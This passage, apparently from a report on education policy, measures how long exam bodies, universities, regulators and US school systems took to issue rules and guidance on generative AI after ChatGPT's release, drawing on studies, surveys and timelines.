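The International Baccalaureate (IB) acted faster than England and was more permissive. On 27 February 2023, 89 days after ChatGPT's release, the Guardian reported that the IB would not ban it. Students could quote the chatbot in their essays if they credited it like any other source, but they could not present its work as their own. This was at least a public statement, and arguably the first written guidance from a large exam body. The IB kept its extended essay, although it was free to change the assessment.

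In the United States, the College Board runs Advanced Placement (AP), courses through which high school students can earn university credit. Its AI rules for the 2023–24 school year varied by subject. It banned generative AI at every stage of AP Art and Design but let computer science students use it for help with code. Students on its two research courses could use AI to explore topics and look for sources, but then had to pass checkpoints with their teacher to show they understood their own work. Bauckham was still discussing checkpoints as an option in April 2026.

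The College Board also changed AP Computer Science Principles, in which students write a program during the year. From May 2024, students answered the written questions about their program in the exam room. A similar redesign would suit an English history essay, since students could work on it for months and then have to explain it under supervision. But the change reaches stage 5 only if AI was the reason for it, and the College Board was revising the course anyway.

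Ireland has gone in the opposite direction from England, giving coursework a larger part in the Leaving Certificate, its main school-leaving qualification. It decided to do this before ChatGPT. In September 2023 the education minister, Norma Foley, cited generative AI when she postponed a plan for teachers to assess their own students, leaving the State Examinations Commission to mark the work instead. But the expansion of coursework went ahead. In the first revised courses, which began in September 2025, projects and other work outside the written exam count for at least 40% of the grade. Using outside examiners spares teachers the awkwardness of grading their own students, but an outside examiner is less able to notice that an essay doesn't sound like the student who submitted it.

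The table gives the dates for each body. The day count is a range or an approximation where only the month or school year is clear.

| Body | Stage reached | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB | 1, arguably 2: students may quote AI with credit | 27 February 2023 | 89 |
| Ofqual | 1: suggests supervised coursework | March 2023 | 91–118 |
| JCQ | 2, and 3 for students: first guidance | 28 March 2023 | 118 |
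| College Board | 3: subject rules for AP | 2023–24 school year | From about 250 |
| Ireland's education minister | 1: cites AI in postponing teacher assessment | September 2023 | 275–304 |
| JCQ | No new stage: first revision | 2 February 2024 | 429 |
| JCQ | 3 for schools, arguably 4: second revision and staff materials | By 30 April 2025 | 882 at most |
| Ofqual | No new stage: letter demanding stronger measures | 2 March 2026 | 1,188 |
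| Ofqual | 2: briefing pack for schools | 9 March 2026 | 1,195 |
| Ofqual | 2: advice note for boards | 27 April 2026 | 1,244 |
| English exam boards | 3: new authentication forms | 1 September 2026 | 1,371 |
| Ofqual | No new stage: promises proposals on A level coursework | 18 November 2026 | 1,449 |
| Ofqual and English exam boards | 5: redesigned A level coursework | Not reached by 30 November 2026 | More than 1,461 |

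## How long universities and their regulators took

On 3 January 2023, the day New York's schools confirmed their block, Aarhus University in Denmark became the first of the world's top 500 universities to issue a ChatGPT policy. It barred students from using the chatbot in exams, even if a lecturer would have allowed it. Four months later, nearly three-quarters of the 500 still had no policy. England's higher education regulator took almost four years to publish guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI.

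### The first five months

Xiao and colleagues searched the official websites of the top 500 universities in the 2022 QS World University Rankings. By the end of their search on 2 May 2023, 153 days after ChatGPT's release, they had found policies at 132 of them, or 26.4%. They could date 126 of these.

| By | Day | Universities with a policy | Share still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | 31 | 0 | 100% |
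| 31 January 2023 | 62 | 9 | 98% |
| 28 February 2023 | 90 | 37 | 93% |
| 31 March 2023 | 121 | 81 | 84% |
| 30 April 2023 | 151 | 122 | 76% |
| 2 May 2023 | 153 | 132, including 6 undated | 74% |

The dated policies took between 34 and 153 days, with an average of 107 and a median of 113. These figures describe only the quickest quarter of the group, because the other 368 universities are right-censored at day 153.

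The researchers stopped observing all 368 universities on the same day, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is the last column of the table. It stood at about 74% when the data ended, so the median reaction time for the whole group is more than 153 days, whatever the median among the responders. The first quarter of the universities took about 150 days to adopt a policy. At April's pace, half would have had one by late July, around day 240. That guess may be optimistic, since the keenest universities had already acted and many others were about to start their summer break.

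Some of the 368 universities without a policy had less reason to hurry. Xiao and colleagues list China, Russia and Iran as countries that had banned ChatGPT, and they count the 45 ranked universities there as having no policy. Excluding them raises the share with a policy to 29%, so the median university still had no policy by day 153.

A "policy" in this study could range from a change to the misconduct rules to a page of advice for lecturers. Of the 132 universities, 34 (7% of the 500) had amended their academic integrity rules to cover AI, which is the clearest evidence of a binding rule (stage 3). Forty had guidelines for teaching staff, often with sample wording for a course syllabus, and 19 had guidelines for students.

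The split between 43 universities that banned ChatGPT and 89 that "embraced" it also exaggerates how much they disagreed. Harvard, which acted on day 51, counts as a ban because it generally prohibited AI in assessed work, though schools and lecturers could allow it. New York University, which acted a day later, counts as an embrace because it set essentially no restrictions and expected lecturers to tell students what was allowed. Students at both universities had to find out what their lecturer wanted, and the main difference was which rule applied if the lecturer had not said.

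### Which countries were quick

Xiao and colleagues found the lowest average reaction times in the Netherlands, Denmark and the United States, and concluded that European and North American universities were more responsive. But those averages leave out every university without a policy. Including them, as the last column below does, changes the order of the countries.

| Country or region | Universities in the top 500 | With a policy by day 153 | Average days, dated policies only | Day on which half had a policy |
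|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 6 | 5 | 108 | 118 |
| Australia | 26 | 18 | 112 | 122–151 |
| Denmark | 5 | 3 | 91 | 144 |
| Canada | 17 | 9 | 107 | 144–153 |
| United States | 87 | 43 | 99 | More than 153 |
| United Kingdom | 49 | 23 | 111 | More than 153 |
| Japan | 16 | 7 | 134 | More than 153 |
| Netherlands | 13 | 5 | 88 | More than 153 |
| Germany | 31 | 2 | 115 | More than 153 |

Average policy dates can mislead because they leave out universities without a policy. Denmark's three policies came on days 34, 94 and 144, an average of 91 days, but it has five universities in the ranking, so most of them had no policy until day 144. The Netherlands has the lowest average, although eight of its 13 universities had published nothing. Australia was one of the few places where most universities had a policy, despite its late average date. The United States was one policy short of half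 its universities.

Europe as a whole was slow. Germany had two policies among 31 universities and France one among 11, while Italy and Spain had none among 26. (The paper's text also puts Japan below 10%, but its own table shows seven policies among 16 universities.)

To find out which universities acted first, Xiao and colleagues fitted a logit model, which estimates how the odds of an event change with each of several factors. Each university contributed one observation per day until it issued a policy or the data ended, about 70,000 in all. This properly accounts for universities that still had no policy when the data ended, because each counts as 153 days of waiting.

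A university's odds of issuing a policy on any given day were about 20% higher for every ten more points on QS's 100-point academic reputation score, and more than 50% higher for every ten more points on Google's index of searches for "ChatGPT". The odds were nearly three times as high in five English-speaking countries as elsewhere. These figures are converted from the coefficients.

The reputation result is the easiest to believe. The search result is the strongest statistically, but searches for ChatGPT were rising while universities were drafting policies, and the model as listed has no separate term for time. The result may therefore reflect little more than the time it takes to write a policy. The search index also doesn't measure whether people liked ChatGPT, although the paper calls it "sentiment". The language result is doubtful too, because the model already has a separate term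 for each country and language does not vary between universities in the same country.

In the study, the number of universities in a country that had already issued a policy had no detectable effect on whether others followed. Among universities that did issue one, a ban was less likely where more of their peers had already banned the tool, but this result rests on only about 40 bans and a model with more than ten explanatory factors. In the same model, English-speaking universities were more likely to ban ChatGPT, yet in the raw counts bans made up 28% of policies in English-speaking countries and 44% elsewhere. A much larger sample would be needed to trust a result that reverses when controls are added.

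### Later counts

Several teams repeated the exercise over the next 18 months, but none of them simply rechecked the same 500 universities.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (McDonald, Johri and colleagues, 2024) draws on a search of 131 American research universities' websites in October and November 2023. *Generative AI in Higher Education: A Global Perspective* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2024) covers the ten highest-ranked universities in each of six world regions, with searches ending in January 2024. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares leading universities in the United States, Japan and China, using documents released by November 2024. The table also includes a study of 104 leading American universities by Wang and colleagues.

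| Study | Universities | Last day covered | What counted | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 87 in the US, from the world top 500 | 153 | A policy on the official website | 49% |
| McDonald and colleagues | 131 US research universities | 361 | Any mention of generative AI in the classroom | 89% |
| Jin and colleagues | 60, ten from each of six regions | 416 | An official university-wide document on teaching or assessment | 68% |
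| Wang and colleagues | 104 leading US universities | About 500 | A clear stance, including leaving it to instructors | 64% |
| Li and colleagues | 31 top-ranked US universities | 731 at most | A university-wide guideline | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | 37 Japanese universities in a government excellence scheme | 731 at most | A university-wide guideline | 73% |
| Li and colleagues | 42 leading Chinese universities | 731 at most | A university-wide guideline | 14% |

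The American rows do not form a single trend because the studies used different definitions and samples. The share rises from 49% to 89%, drops to 64% and then reaches 100%, but the drop does not mean that universities scrapped their policies over the winter of 2023–24. McDonald and colleagues accepted any mention of generative AI in teaching, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for a clear position, and many universities had published plenty of advice without taking one. The 31 universities in the last row are among the most prestigious in the country, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such universities act sooner.

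Some conclusions hold despite the differences. In the United States, half of the leading universities probably had written guidance soon after day 153, and nearly all research universities had published something within a year. In China the median is more than 700 days, because only six of the 42 universities had a guideline by November 2024, and only one of those dated from 2023. Half of the 37 Japanese universities had acted by November 2024, but the published counts do not show when they reached that share.

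The regional sample covers places that the other samples leave out. All ten universities in Oceania had a document by day 416, as did nine in North America, eight in Europe, six in Africa, five in Asia and three in Latin America. These are each region's highest-ranked universities, so the typical African or Latin American university was probably slower than those in the sample.

None of these later studies gives a distribution of reaction times like the one for early 2023. Jin and colleagues explain that new policies often replace older ones on the same page and that archived versions are hard to find. A count on a single date gives a maximum reaction time for each university with a policy and a minimum for each one without. Repeating the count for the same universities every few months would give tighter bounds.

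The American documents also show how much universities left to their lecturers. McDonald and colleagues found that 63% of the 116 universities they analysed encouraged the use of generative AI. Half supplied sample classroom activities that used it, and 54% gave advice on designing assignments that discouraged it. On detection software, 44% advised against it and 23% explained how to use it. The researchers warned that this advice could burden lecturers, because much of it amounted to telling them to redesign their teaching. A university that issues such advice has reached stage 2, but its lecturers still have to do the redesign.

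### What the policies still leave open

More than three years after ChatGPT's release, students in Australia still could not always tell from the rules what they were allowed to do, even though most leading universities there had a policy within five months. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) checked 15 hypothetical cases of a student using AI against the public documents of 20 Australian universities, collected on 21 and 22 July 2026 (days 1,329 and 1,330). Twelve cases combined four kinds of help, from an outline to a largely AI-written first draft, with full, false or no disclosure. The other three covered using AI to find sources that the student then checked, invented references, and an outline made with AI when the assignment explicitly forbade it.

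| Result under the written rules | Combinations of case and university | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly permitted, without conditions | 0 | 0% |
| Permitted with conditions | 27 | 9% |
| Possible breach | 97 | 32% |
| Clearly prohibited | 120 | 40% |
| No supportable answer | 56 | 19% |

All 20 universities clearly prohibited students from using AI when the assignment banned it. At 16 of them, the documents did not make clear whether students could use AI to find sources if they then checked those sources. At 11, it was unclear whether students could use AI for an outline if they disclosed it. The rules were generally clearer about AI-written text in the final essay than about AI help in preparing it.

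In 100 of the 300 combinations, the university's binding rules did not mention generative AI, although guidance covered it in 88 of those. The binding rules at Curtin University, RMIT University and the University of Tasmania did not mention it in any of the 15 cases. On a strict reading, those three universities had still not reached stage 3 after 1,329 days, though their general misconduct rules might cover some of the cases.

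A default rule did much to make up for that silence. Curtin's guidance required written permission to use AI, which left only one case unresolved. RMIT's guidance referred students to each course's requirements but set no rule for courses that had none, which left ten cases unresolved.

Poudyal chose the universities for variety, so the percentages do not describe the whole sector. The study also covers only written rules, not their enforcement. A second coder independently coded a quarter of the combinations and agreed with the first on only 57% of them. The two often disagreed about whether a rule clearly banned something or only might ban it. If careful readers cannot agree on what a policy prohibits, they are unlikely to agree on when the prohibition began, so dates for binding rules at universities are less trustworthy than dates for guidance.

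### Two regulators and a university

Regulators can push universities from guidance towards redesign. The table covers Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), England's Office for Students, and the University of Sydney, which has published a timetable for the later stages.

| Day | Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 at most | 2023 | TEQSA publishes its first guide to assessment reform | 2 |
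| 551 | 3 June 2024 | TEQSA asks every provider for an action plan | No new stage |
| 581 | 3 July 2024 | Action plans due | No new stage |
| 702–731 | November 2024 | TEQSA publishes a toolkit based on the plans | No new stage |
| 918 | 5 June 2025 | Office for Students sets out its approach | 1 |
| 1,006–1,035 | September 2025 | TEQSA publishes guidance on carrying out reform | No new stage |
| 1,127 | End of 2025 | Sydney's assessment plans due for every degree | No new stage |
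| 1,274 | 27 May 2026 | Office for Students announces a study of AI | No new stage |
| 1,442 | 11 November 2026 | Office for Students publishes the study and guidance | 2 |
| 1,492 | End of 2026 | Sydney's redesign work due | 5, once students take the new assessments |

### Australia: from plans to redesign

In June 2024, TEQSA gave providers 30 days to submit a credible plan, overseen at the right level of governance, for protecting their degrees from the risks of generative AI. The agency said in its *Artificial intelligence request for information* that it would follow up missing or weak plans and consider using its regulatory powers against any provider that kept failing to submit one. Every provider responded, according to TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies for Australian higher education* (2024).

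A regulator with legal powers and a deadline got a written plan from an entire sector in about a month, though writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Nothing comparable happened when action was voluntary, and even the most eager countries still had universities with no policy after five months.

TEQSA's toolkit contrasts a credible entry with a weak one from an imaginary plan. The credible entry is to update the academic integrity policy by July 2024, with a compliance manager responsible for the work and the academic board overseeing it. The weak entry is to "consider updating" the policy at some point in 2024–2025, with a support manager both doing and overseeing the work. In 2026, no one could tell from the weak entry whether the provider had done what it promised.

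The toolkit also shows how long TEQSA expected the work to take. Updating policies and assessing the risk to every course were jobs for the first 12 months. Continuing to transform the courses and buying licences for approved AI tools would take one to three years. Counting from November 2024, these longer jobs would finish between late 2025 and late 2027, three to five years after ChatGPT's release.

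By September 2025, many institutions were still struggling to make lasting changes, as Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, which TEQSA commissioned. They considered it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty and proposed three ways to make sure students had learned what their degree certified.

One option is to redesign assessment across a whole degree, with several supervised assessments at important points. This may require fewer supervised tasks overall, but lecturers have to coordinate across the programme, and there are few successful examples in degrees where students choose many of their own subjects. A second option is to put at least one secure task in every subject and require students to pass it in order to pass the subject. This is quicker because it fits existing structures and leaves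 each lecturer in charge, but it depends on dozens of separate tasks all being secure. The third option is to coordinate assessment in some parts of the degree and use secure tasks within individual subjects elsewhere.

A university that secures each subject separately can reach stage 5 in some subjects within a teaching term. One that redesigns whole degrees may show no change for years but then have the better system. If a coder recorded only the first changed assessment, the university working subject by subject would look far ahead.

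The guidance is milder than the warning to universities that Future Campus described in *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*. It offers advice that TEQSA says is not meant to be prescriptive, and it is not one of TEQSA's formal guidance notes. Its legal force comes from an older standard that requires students to demonstrate their course's learning outcomes. Exam boards in England similarly relied on an existing rule about students' own work.

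TEQSA had given a firmer signal four months earlier. In May 2025, it announced that it would move from educating universities to a regulatory approach from 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education*. Sydney presents its own reform as preparation for that change.

Sydney divides assessment into two "lanes". Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, with or without AI. In open assessments, students can use AI, and the university tries to teach them to use it responsibly. By the time it published the timetable in 2025, Sydney had written this framework into its policies and assigned all of that year's assessments to a lane. This fits with Poudyal's results, in which Sydney's binding rules settled all 15 cases in July 2026.

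Changing the assessments takes longer. Each school and discipline at Sydney had until the end of 2025 to agree an assessment plan for every degree, major and similar component. The plans record which tasks are secure, which are open and which learning outcomes each one tests. Staff were then to redesign courses and assessments during 2026. Online programmes have longer still, because Sydney defines secure assessment as in-person and supervised. It says all of them are likely to need some in-person assessment by 2027, perhaps at exam centres, at partner institutions or during short residential courses.

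This timetable shows when Sydney planned to act, and individual lecturers may have changed their assignments much earlier. But Sydney, which describes itself as a national and global leader in this reform, still allowed four years from ChatGPT's release for the main redesign. If the work finishes on time, the 2027 academic year will be the first to use only the new assessments.

### England: guidance after 1,442 days

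The Office for Students acted later and at first took a different approach. In June 2025 its director of strategy and delivery set out its position in a blog post (Fleming, *Embracing innovation in higher education*). He described resisting AI as a temporary solution with significant drawbacks, and encouraged universities to experiment. He acknowledged the risk to assessment but added no new requirements. The post also listed eight questions that the regulator would expect universities to have considered, such as whether staff and students understood their AI policies.

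The post's questions give no guidance on how to handle a task, so it counts as a statement (stage 1). British universities already had advice from the Quality Assurance Agency, a separate body, which had briefed its members in February 2024, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament in *Students: Artificial Intelligence*.

The government then promised in a white paper to support the Office for Students in assessing AI's effect on degrees (McVitty, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, 2026). The regulator announced a study with Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching, on 27 May 2026 (Office for Students, *OfS collaborates with Advance HE to conduct research*, 2026). By then, 94% of British undergraduates surveyed for HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) said they used generative AI to help with assessed work.

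The research ran from June to September, and the results came out on 11 November, 168 days after the announcement. The study was quick, but nearly nine-tenths of the 1,442 days between ChatGPT's release and the results had passed before it began. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff and concludes that secure assessments will often be the most effective response to the weaknesses of unsupervised work.

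The regulator, the Office for Students, published guidance for universities alongside the study. Its *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) explains that participants had asked for more clarity about how the regulator's conditions of registration, which universities must meet to stay on its register, apply to AI. Fleming had already reported in June 2025 that uncertainty about the regulator's position might be putting universities off using AI, so the guidance came at least 524 days after the regulator learned of the problem.

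The guidance could be classified in more than one way. McVitty summarises it as steps that institutions must take, including designing assessments that validate what students know. The regulator presents it as effective practice to help institutions "consider how they could" use AI and reduce its risks. Stage 2 is the safer choice because the guidance interprets conditions of registration that were binding before ChatGPT existed.

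It was still a real change from seventeen months earlier, when the regulator had mainly encouraged universities to experiment. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) notes that the regulator was now urging them to consider in-person and closed-book exams, and that it had never before detailed what they might do about AI.

Twenty-three of the 49 British universities in the world's top 500 had a policy by day 153, well over three years before the guidance. The study also found that some institutions had already redesigned assessments, with more closed-book exams and presentations. Those institutions have reached stage 5, but the summary does not include how many there are or when they reached it. TEQSA had collected a written plan from every provider, whereas the Office for Students relied mainly on discussions with people from at least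 127 institutions, which show the range of practices better than how common each one is.

McVitty doubts that the guidance will help universities much with the next stage. She accepts that the regulator has to remind them of their responsibility for standards, but argues that education leaders are already working hard on AI with little money, no roadmap and some resistance from colleagues. She thinks they need help with how to make the changes. There is also open disagreement about which changes to make. Six days after the guidance appeared, a provost objected in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that going back to analogue methods would test students' skills poorly.

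## How long school systems and education ministries took

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT within a month of its release. Almost three years later, only half of American teachers had received any training on AI. Even after a state acts, its decision can take years to reach teachers.

### The first blocks

Mills Rodrigo dates the Los Angeles block to December 2022 (days 1–31) and lists Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland among the districts that soon did the same. In Australia, state education departments run the public schools, so one decision could cover a whole state. New South Wales announced a block in late January 2023. By early February, Queensland, Tasmania, Victoria and Western Australia had also blocked ChatGPT in their public schools, while South Australia chose not to. The states that blocked it took about two months, but the delay made little difference because most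 of it fell in the summer holidays and the blocks arrived around the start of the school year.

Most of the blocks with a known outcome did not last. In October 2023, Australia's education ministers backed a national framework that allowed schools to use generative AI from 2024. New York dropped its block in May 2023, and that August the Los Angeles superintendent said the district was looking into a more permissive policy. It is unclear exactly when the Los Angeles block ended, but by the summer of 2026, students there aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools if they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive.

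Los Angeles blocked AI again at the start of September 2026, cutting off generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students in the same week that New York announced its moratorium for younger pupils. The decision surprised the school board and parents, Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Campaigners who had come to a meeting to demand restrictions thanked the district instead. A researcher who recorded only the policies in force that month would date the Los Angeles response to about day 1,371, although the district had been among the first in the country to act.

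Cheating was the main worry behind the bans in the winter of 2022–23, but *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) traces the new bans to campaigns by parents, teachers and community groups, amid public concern about student data and wellbeing and doubts that AI improves learning. The new bans are also harder to carry out. In 2022, a district had to block one website, but generative AI is now part of many of the digital tools students use. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes a ban as very difficult technically.

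### When the states published guidance

State education departments moved much more slowly than the fastest districts. In the autumn of 2023, the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research centre at Arizona State University, asked all 50 states and the District of Columbia about their plans for AI guidance. Axios' *How states are guiding schools to think about AI* reports that only California and Oregon had issued guidance, both since the centre's first poll in August. Another 11 were drafting guidance, 21 had no plans to issue any, and 17 did not reply.

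Several organisations have counted since, including the reference site Ballotpedia, in *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, and the national association of state school boards, in *States Take Next Steps on Governing AI Use in Schools*. The fullest list is a directory by Playlab, which helps educators build AI tools. An earlier version, *AI State Policies*, gives the total for June 2026. Chalkbeat (2026) made its own count in September.

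| When | Day | States with guidance | Share of states without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 244–274 | 0 | 100% | Axios |
| November 2023 | 336–365 | 2 | 96% | Axios |
| August 2025 | 975–1,005 | 27 | 46% | Ballotpedia |
| End of 2025 | 1,127 | 34 | 32% | NASBE |
| June 2026 | 1,279–1,308 | 37 | 26% | Playlab |
| 2 September 2026 | 1,372 | At least 37 | 26% at most | Chalkbeat |
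| Later in September 2026 | 1,386–1,400 | 40 | 20% | Playlab |

Half the states had published guidance by January 2025, based on release dates for individual states. The counts in the table show only that this had happened by August 2025, about 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Playlab's directory lists at least 24 states with guidance by the end of 2024, excluding two doubtful cases, and Georgia followed in January 2025, which makes 25. The excluded cases are Tennessee, where the school boards' association wrote the document and the state itself has issued no guidance, and Maine, whose toolkit the directory dates to 2024 but Ballotpedia dates to 20 February 2025.

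The median is therefore about 26 months (days 763–793), and 33 months is an upper limit. Some of the documents contain little guidance. New Jersey's, for instance, is a glossary with a list of resources, and a strict coder might not count it as written guidance (stage 2). Maine would then be the 25th state, on day 813, so the median would hardly change. Ballotpedia's count is lower probably because it is missing some documents, since the site asks readers to send in any it has overlooked.

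States' plans in 2023 were a poor guide to what they did. Of the 11 states that were drafting guidance that November, Nebraska, New York and Pennsylvania had no entry in Playlab's directory in September 2026, and Vermont didn't publish until 27 January 2026, 1,154 days after ChatGPT's release. Of the four states that had wanted to leave the matter to their districts, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming have issued guidance and Iowa has not.

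Twenty-six months is quick for American education policy. Chalkbeat points out that the first state restrictions on phones in schools came in 2023, 16 years after the iPhone's release.

### Advice and obligation

Almost none of this guidance is binding. California's opens with a statement that it is "in no way, required to be followed". In *States and AI*, Harrison and Dusseault (2026) examined 20 states that had acted early on AI in education and found that 16 had issued guidance, all of it non-binding. States can revise such documents easily, and North Carolina updated its guidance 20 times in two years. Districts that copied the first version into their own policies would have had to revise them repeatedly to stay current.

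State guidance is weakest on academic integrity, the problem that made ChatGPT urgent. Chalkbeat's review found that the documents often cover it in a page or a few paragraphs, and have more on AI literacy and ways for teachers to save time. More than a third of states warn schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, but many of them offer little else beyond rules on acceptable use. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) found plenty of frameworks and glossaries but few clear policies. Illinois officials used ChatGPT to help draft 409 pages of advice, which the state published in July 2026, eight days after the deadline in state law.

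A growing number of states require their districts to have an AI policy. The table draws on a briefing by the Education Commission of the States, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) and Playlab's directory.

| State | Year of law or rule | What districts must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 2024 | Adopt a policy on AI in teaching and assignments, and report it to the state |
| Arkansas | 2025 | Define authorised uses and leave final decisions to a human |
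| Ohio | 2025 | Adopt a policy by 1 July 2026 |
| Idaho | 2026 | Adopt a policy in line with the state framework |
| Maryland | 2026 | Adopt a policy in line with state guidance and appoint an AI coordinator |
| Virginia | 2026 | Adopt and enforce policies consistent with state guidance |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Adopt a written policy before the 2027–28 school year |
| Florida | 2026 | Adopt a policy in line with the state board's rule by 1 July 2027 |

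Other totals differ because they count different things. Chalkbeat counted at least 13 states with any law on AI in education, though many of those laws only require an agency to write guidance. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), a tracker last updated in November 2026, lists at least 11 states with what it calls a comprehensive policy.

After a state adopts a mandate, there is a further wait while districts comply. Florida's state board adopted its rule on 16 September 2026, day 1,386, and its districts have until day 1,674 to comply. The rule covers parental consent, a non-AI alternative for students who opt out, academic integrity and teacher training, so a nominal AI policy would not be enough.

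The obligations also leave many decisions to local boards. In late July 2026, after Virginia passed its law, the school board in Manassas City voted down a proposal to add AI misuse to the student code of conduct. The proposal would have let students use AI only with a teacher's permission and required them to cite it, with penalties up to expulsion. One board member, also a teacher, objected that it would burden teachers without giving them any way to identify AI-written work.

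### Ohio's deadline

Tennessee's law requiring AI policies in schools came a year before Ohio's, although Ohio is often called the first state to require them, including by NASBE and in WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026). Ohio is still the better case for measuring how long a mandate takes, because its law set separate deadlines for the state and the districts.

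The legislature put the requirement in the 2025 state budget. Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) reported it on 8 July 2025, day 951. The education department had until 31 December to write a model policy, and Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) announced it with a day to spare. Districts then had six months to adopt that model or write their own. Their deadline was 1 July 2026, day 1,309, according to the department's page *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*. (Harrison and Dusseault give 31 July.)

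Nearly three-quarters of those 1,309 days passed before the mandate became law, leaving the department and the districts to share the remaining year. Some boards waited until close to the deadline. Beaver Local's was still discussing the requirement in June 2026, the Morning Journal reported in *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026).

A board could comply quickly by adopting the state's template as written. The law firm KJK warned in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that this would make a district compliant but would not by itself make it safe. The firm saw the widest gap between compliance and safety in special education.

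There appears to be no public count of the Ohio districts that met the deadline, although the Dayton Daily News reported that the legislature had told the department to collect data on how schools use AI. In late September, Haq (2026) reported in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* that each district was implementing its policy in its own way. By contrast, Australia's university regulator could report that every provider had sent in a plan.

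A coder should therefore treat day 1,309 as the deadline for Ohio's districts to have a policy. Each district's adoption date is in its board's minutes. The law binds the boards rather than the students, so whether a 15-year-old in Ohio faces a binding rule (stage 3) depends on the local policy.

### How much reached teachers

The first national surveys found few districts with AI rules for students. CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI* reports that in autumn 2023, the research organisation RAND found that only 5% of districts had adopted an AI policy for students and 31% were developing one. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* reports that 18% of the 3,631 principals RAND surveyed in spring 2024 said their school or district had provided guidance on AI for staff, teachers or students. The figure was 25% in the schools with the fewest poor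 students and 13% in those with the most.

Districts put more effort into training, apparently because their leaders thought AI might make teachers' jobs easier. In RAND's interviews, reported in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), district leaders gave this as their main reason for focusing on getting teachers to use AI. They focused less on writing rules for students.

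RAND asked districts whether they had trained teachers, while the research arm of Education Week, a newspaper for school staff, asked teachers whether they had received any training. The table combines results from Education Week (2025), from its report on the autumn 2025 survey and from Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*

| When | Districts that had trained teachers | Teachers with any AI training |
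|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% (autumn) | 13% |
| Spring 2024 | No survey | About 30% |
| Autumn 2024 | 48% | 42–43% |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 75%, if districts kept to their plans | 50% |
| Winter 2026 | No survey | 58% |

The median teacher had therefore received some training by the autumn of 2025, before or during a survey that ran from day 1,029 to day 1,069. This is a generous measure of delivery (stage 4) because it counts a single session. In the winter of 2026, only 22% of teachers had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training. Heubeck also reports that many schools go no further than using AI to save time on emails and lesson plans, which does little to help a teacher who suspects that a student used AI to write an essay.

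The districts' plans for 2025 were probably too optimistic. In the autumn of 2023, districts' plans implied that 60% would have trained teachers by the end of that school year, but only 48% had by the autumn of 2024. That was a rise of 25 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 37 planned. If districts fell short by the same proportion the next year, about 66% would have trained teachers by the autumn of 2025. This estimate is rough because RAND surveyed a different number of districts each year, but it is closer than the districts' plans to the 50% of teachers who reported any training.

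The averages also hide a large gap between rich and poor districts. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive. RAND expected the gap to persist even as more districts offered training.

Many teachers started using AI without waiting for their school systems to act. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received training or information about it from someone at their school (GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026)).

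Fewer teachers have received written guidance than training. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026 (days 1,167–1,188), Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers about guidance on using AI for ten tasks in their own work. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 34% received no guidance on any of the tasks and 48% received only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared norms. The remaining 18% had some formal guidance, but fewer than one in ten teachers had it for any particular task. On grading and feedback, 58% had no guidance of either kind.

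At least 34 states, more than two-thirds, had reached stage 2 by then by publishing guidance, but only 18% of teachers in Gallup's survey had received anything official on how to use AI in their work. Some of the others may have worked in a district with a policy they had never seen, which for them is much the same as having no policy. RAND's figure for principals two years earlier was also 18%, but the questions were too different to show whether anything had improved. Gallup also asked only about teachers' own use of AI, so its results don't show how many teachers had rules for their students.

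State education technology officials may not know about all the guidance either. In a 2025 national survey, 40% of respondents said their state had issued AI guidance, up from 2% in 2023 (Education Week, 2025). By August 2025, Ballotpedia had found guidance in 54% of states. The two figures need not match, because the survey counted officials rather than states.

Montana shows why a state's publication of AI guidelines is a poor indicator of what happens in classrooms. The state issued its guidelines in October 2025, and the school boards' association released sample wording for local policies that autumn. In June 2026, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of the wording to adopt (GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026)), so their teachers did not yet have a local policy to learn about.

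### National ministries and UNESCO

Several national ministries published something within a year. The table shows the first document on generative AI in schools from each of six countries.

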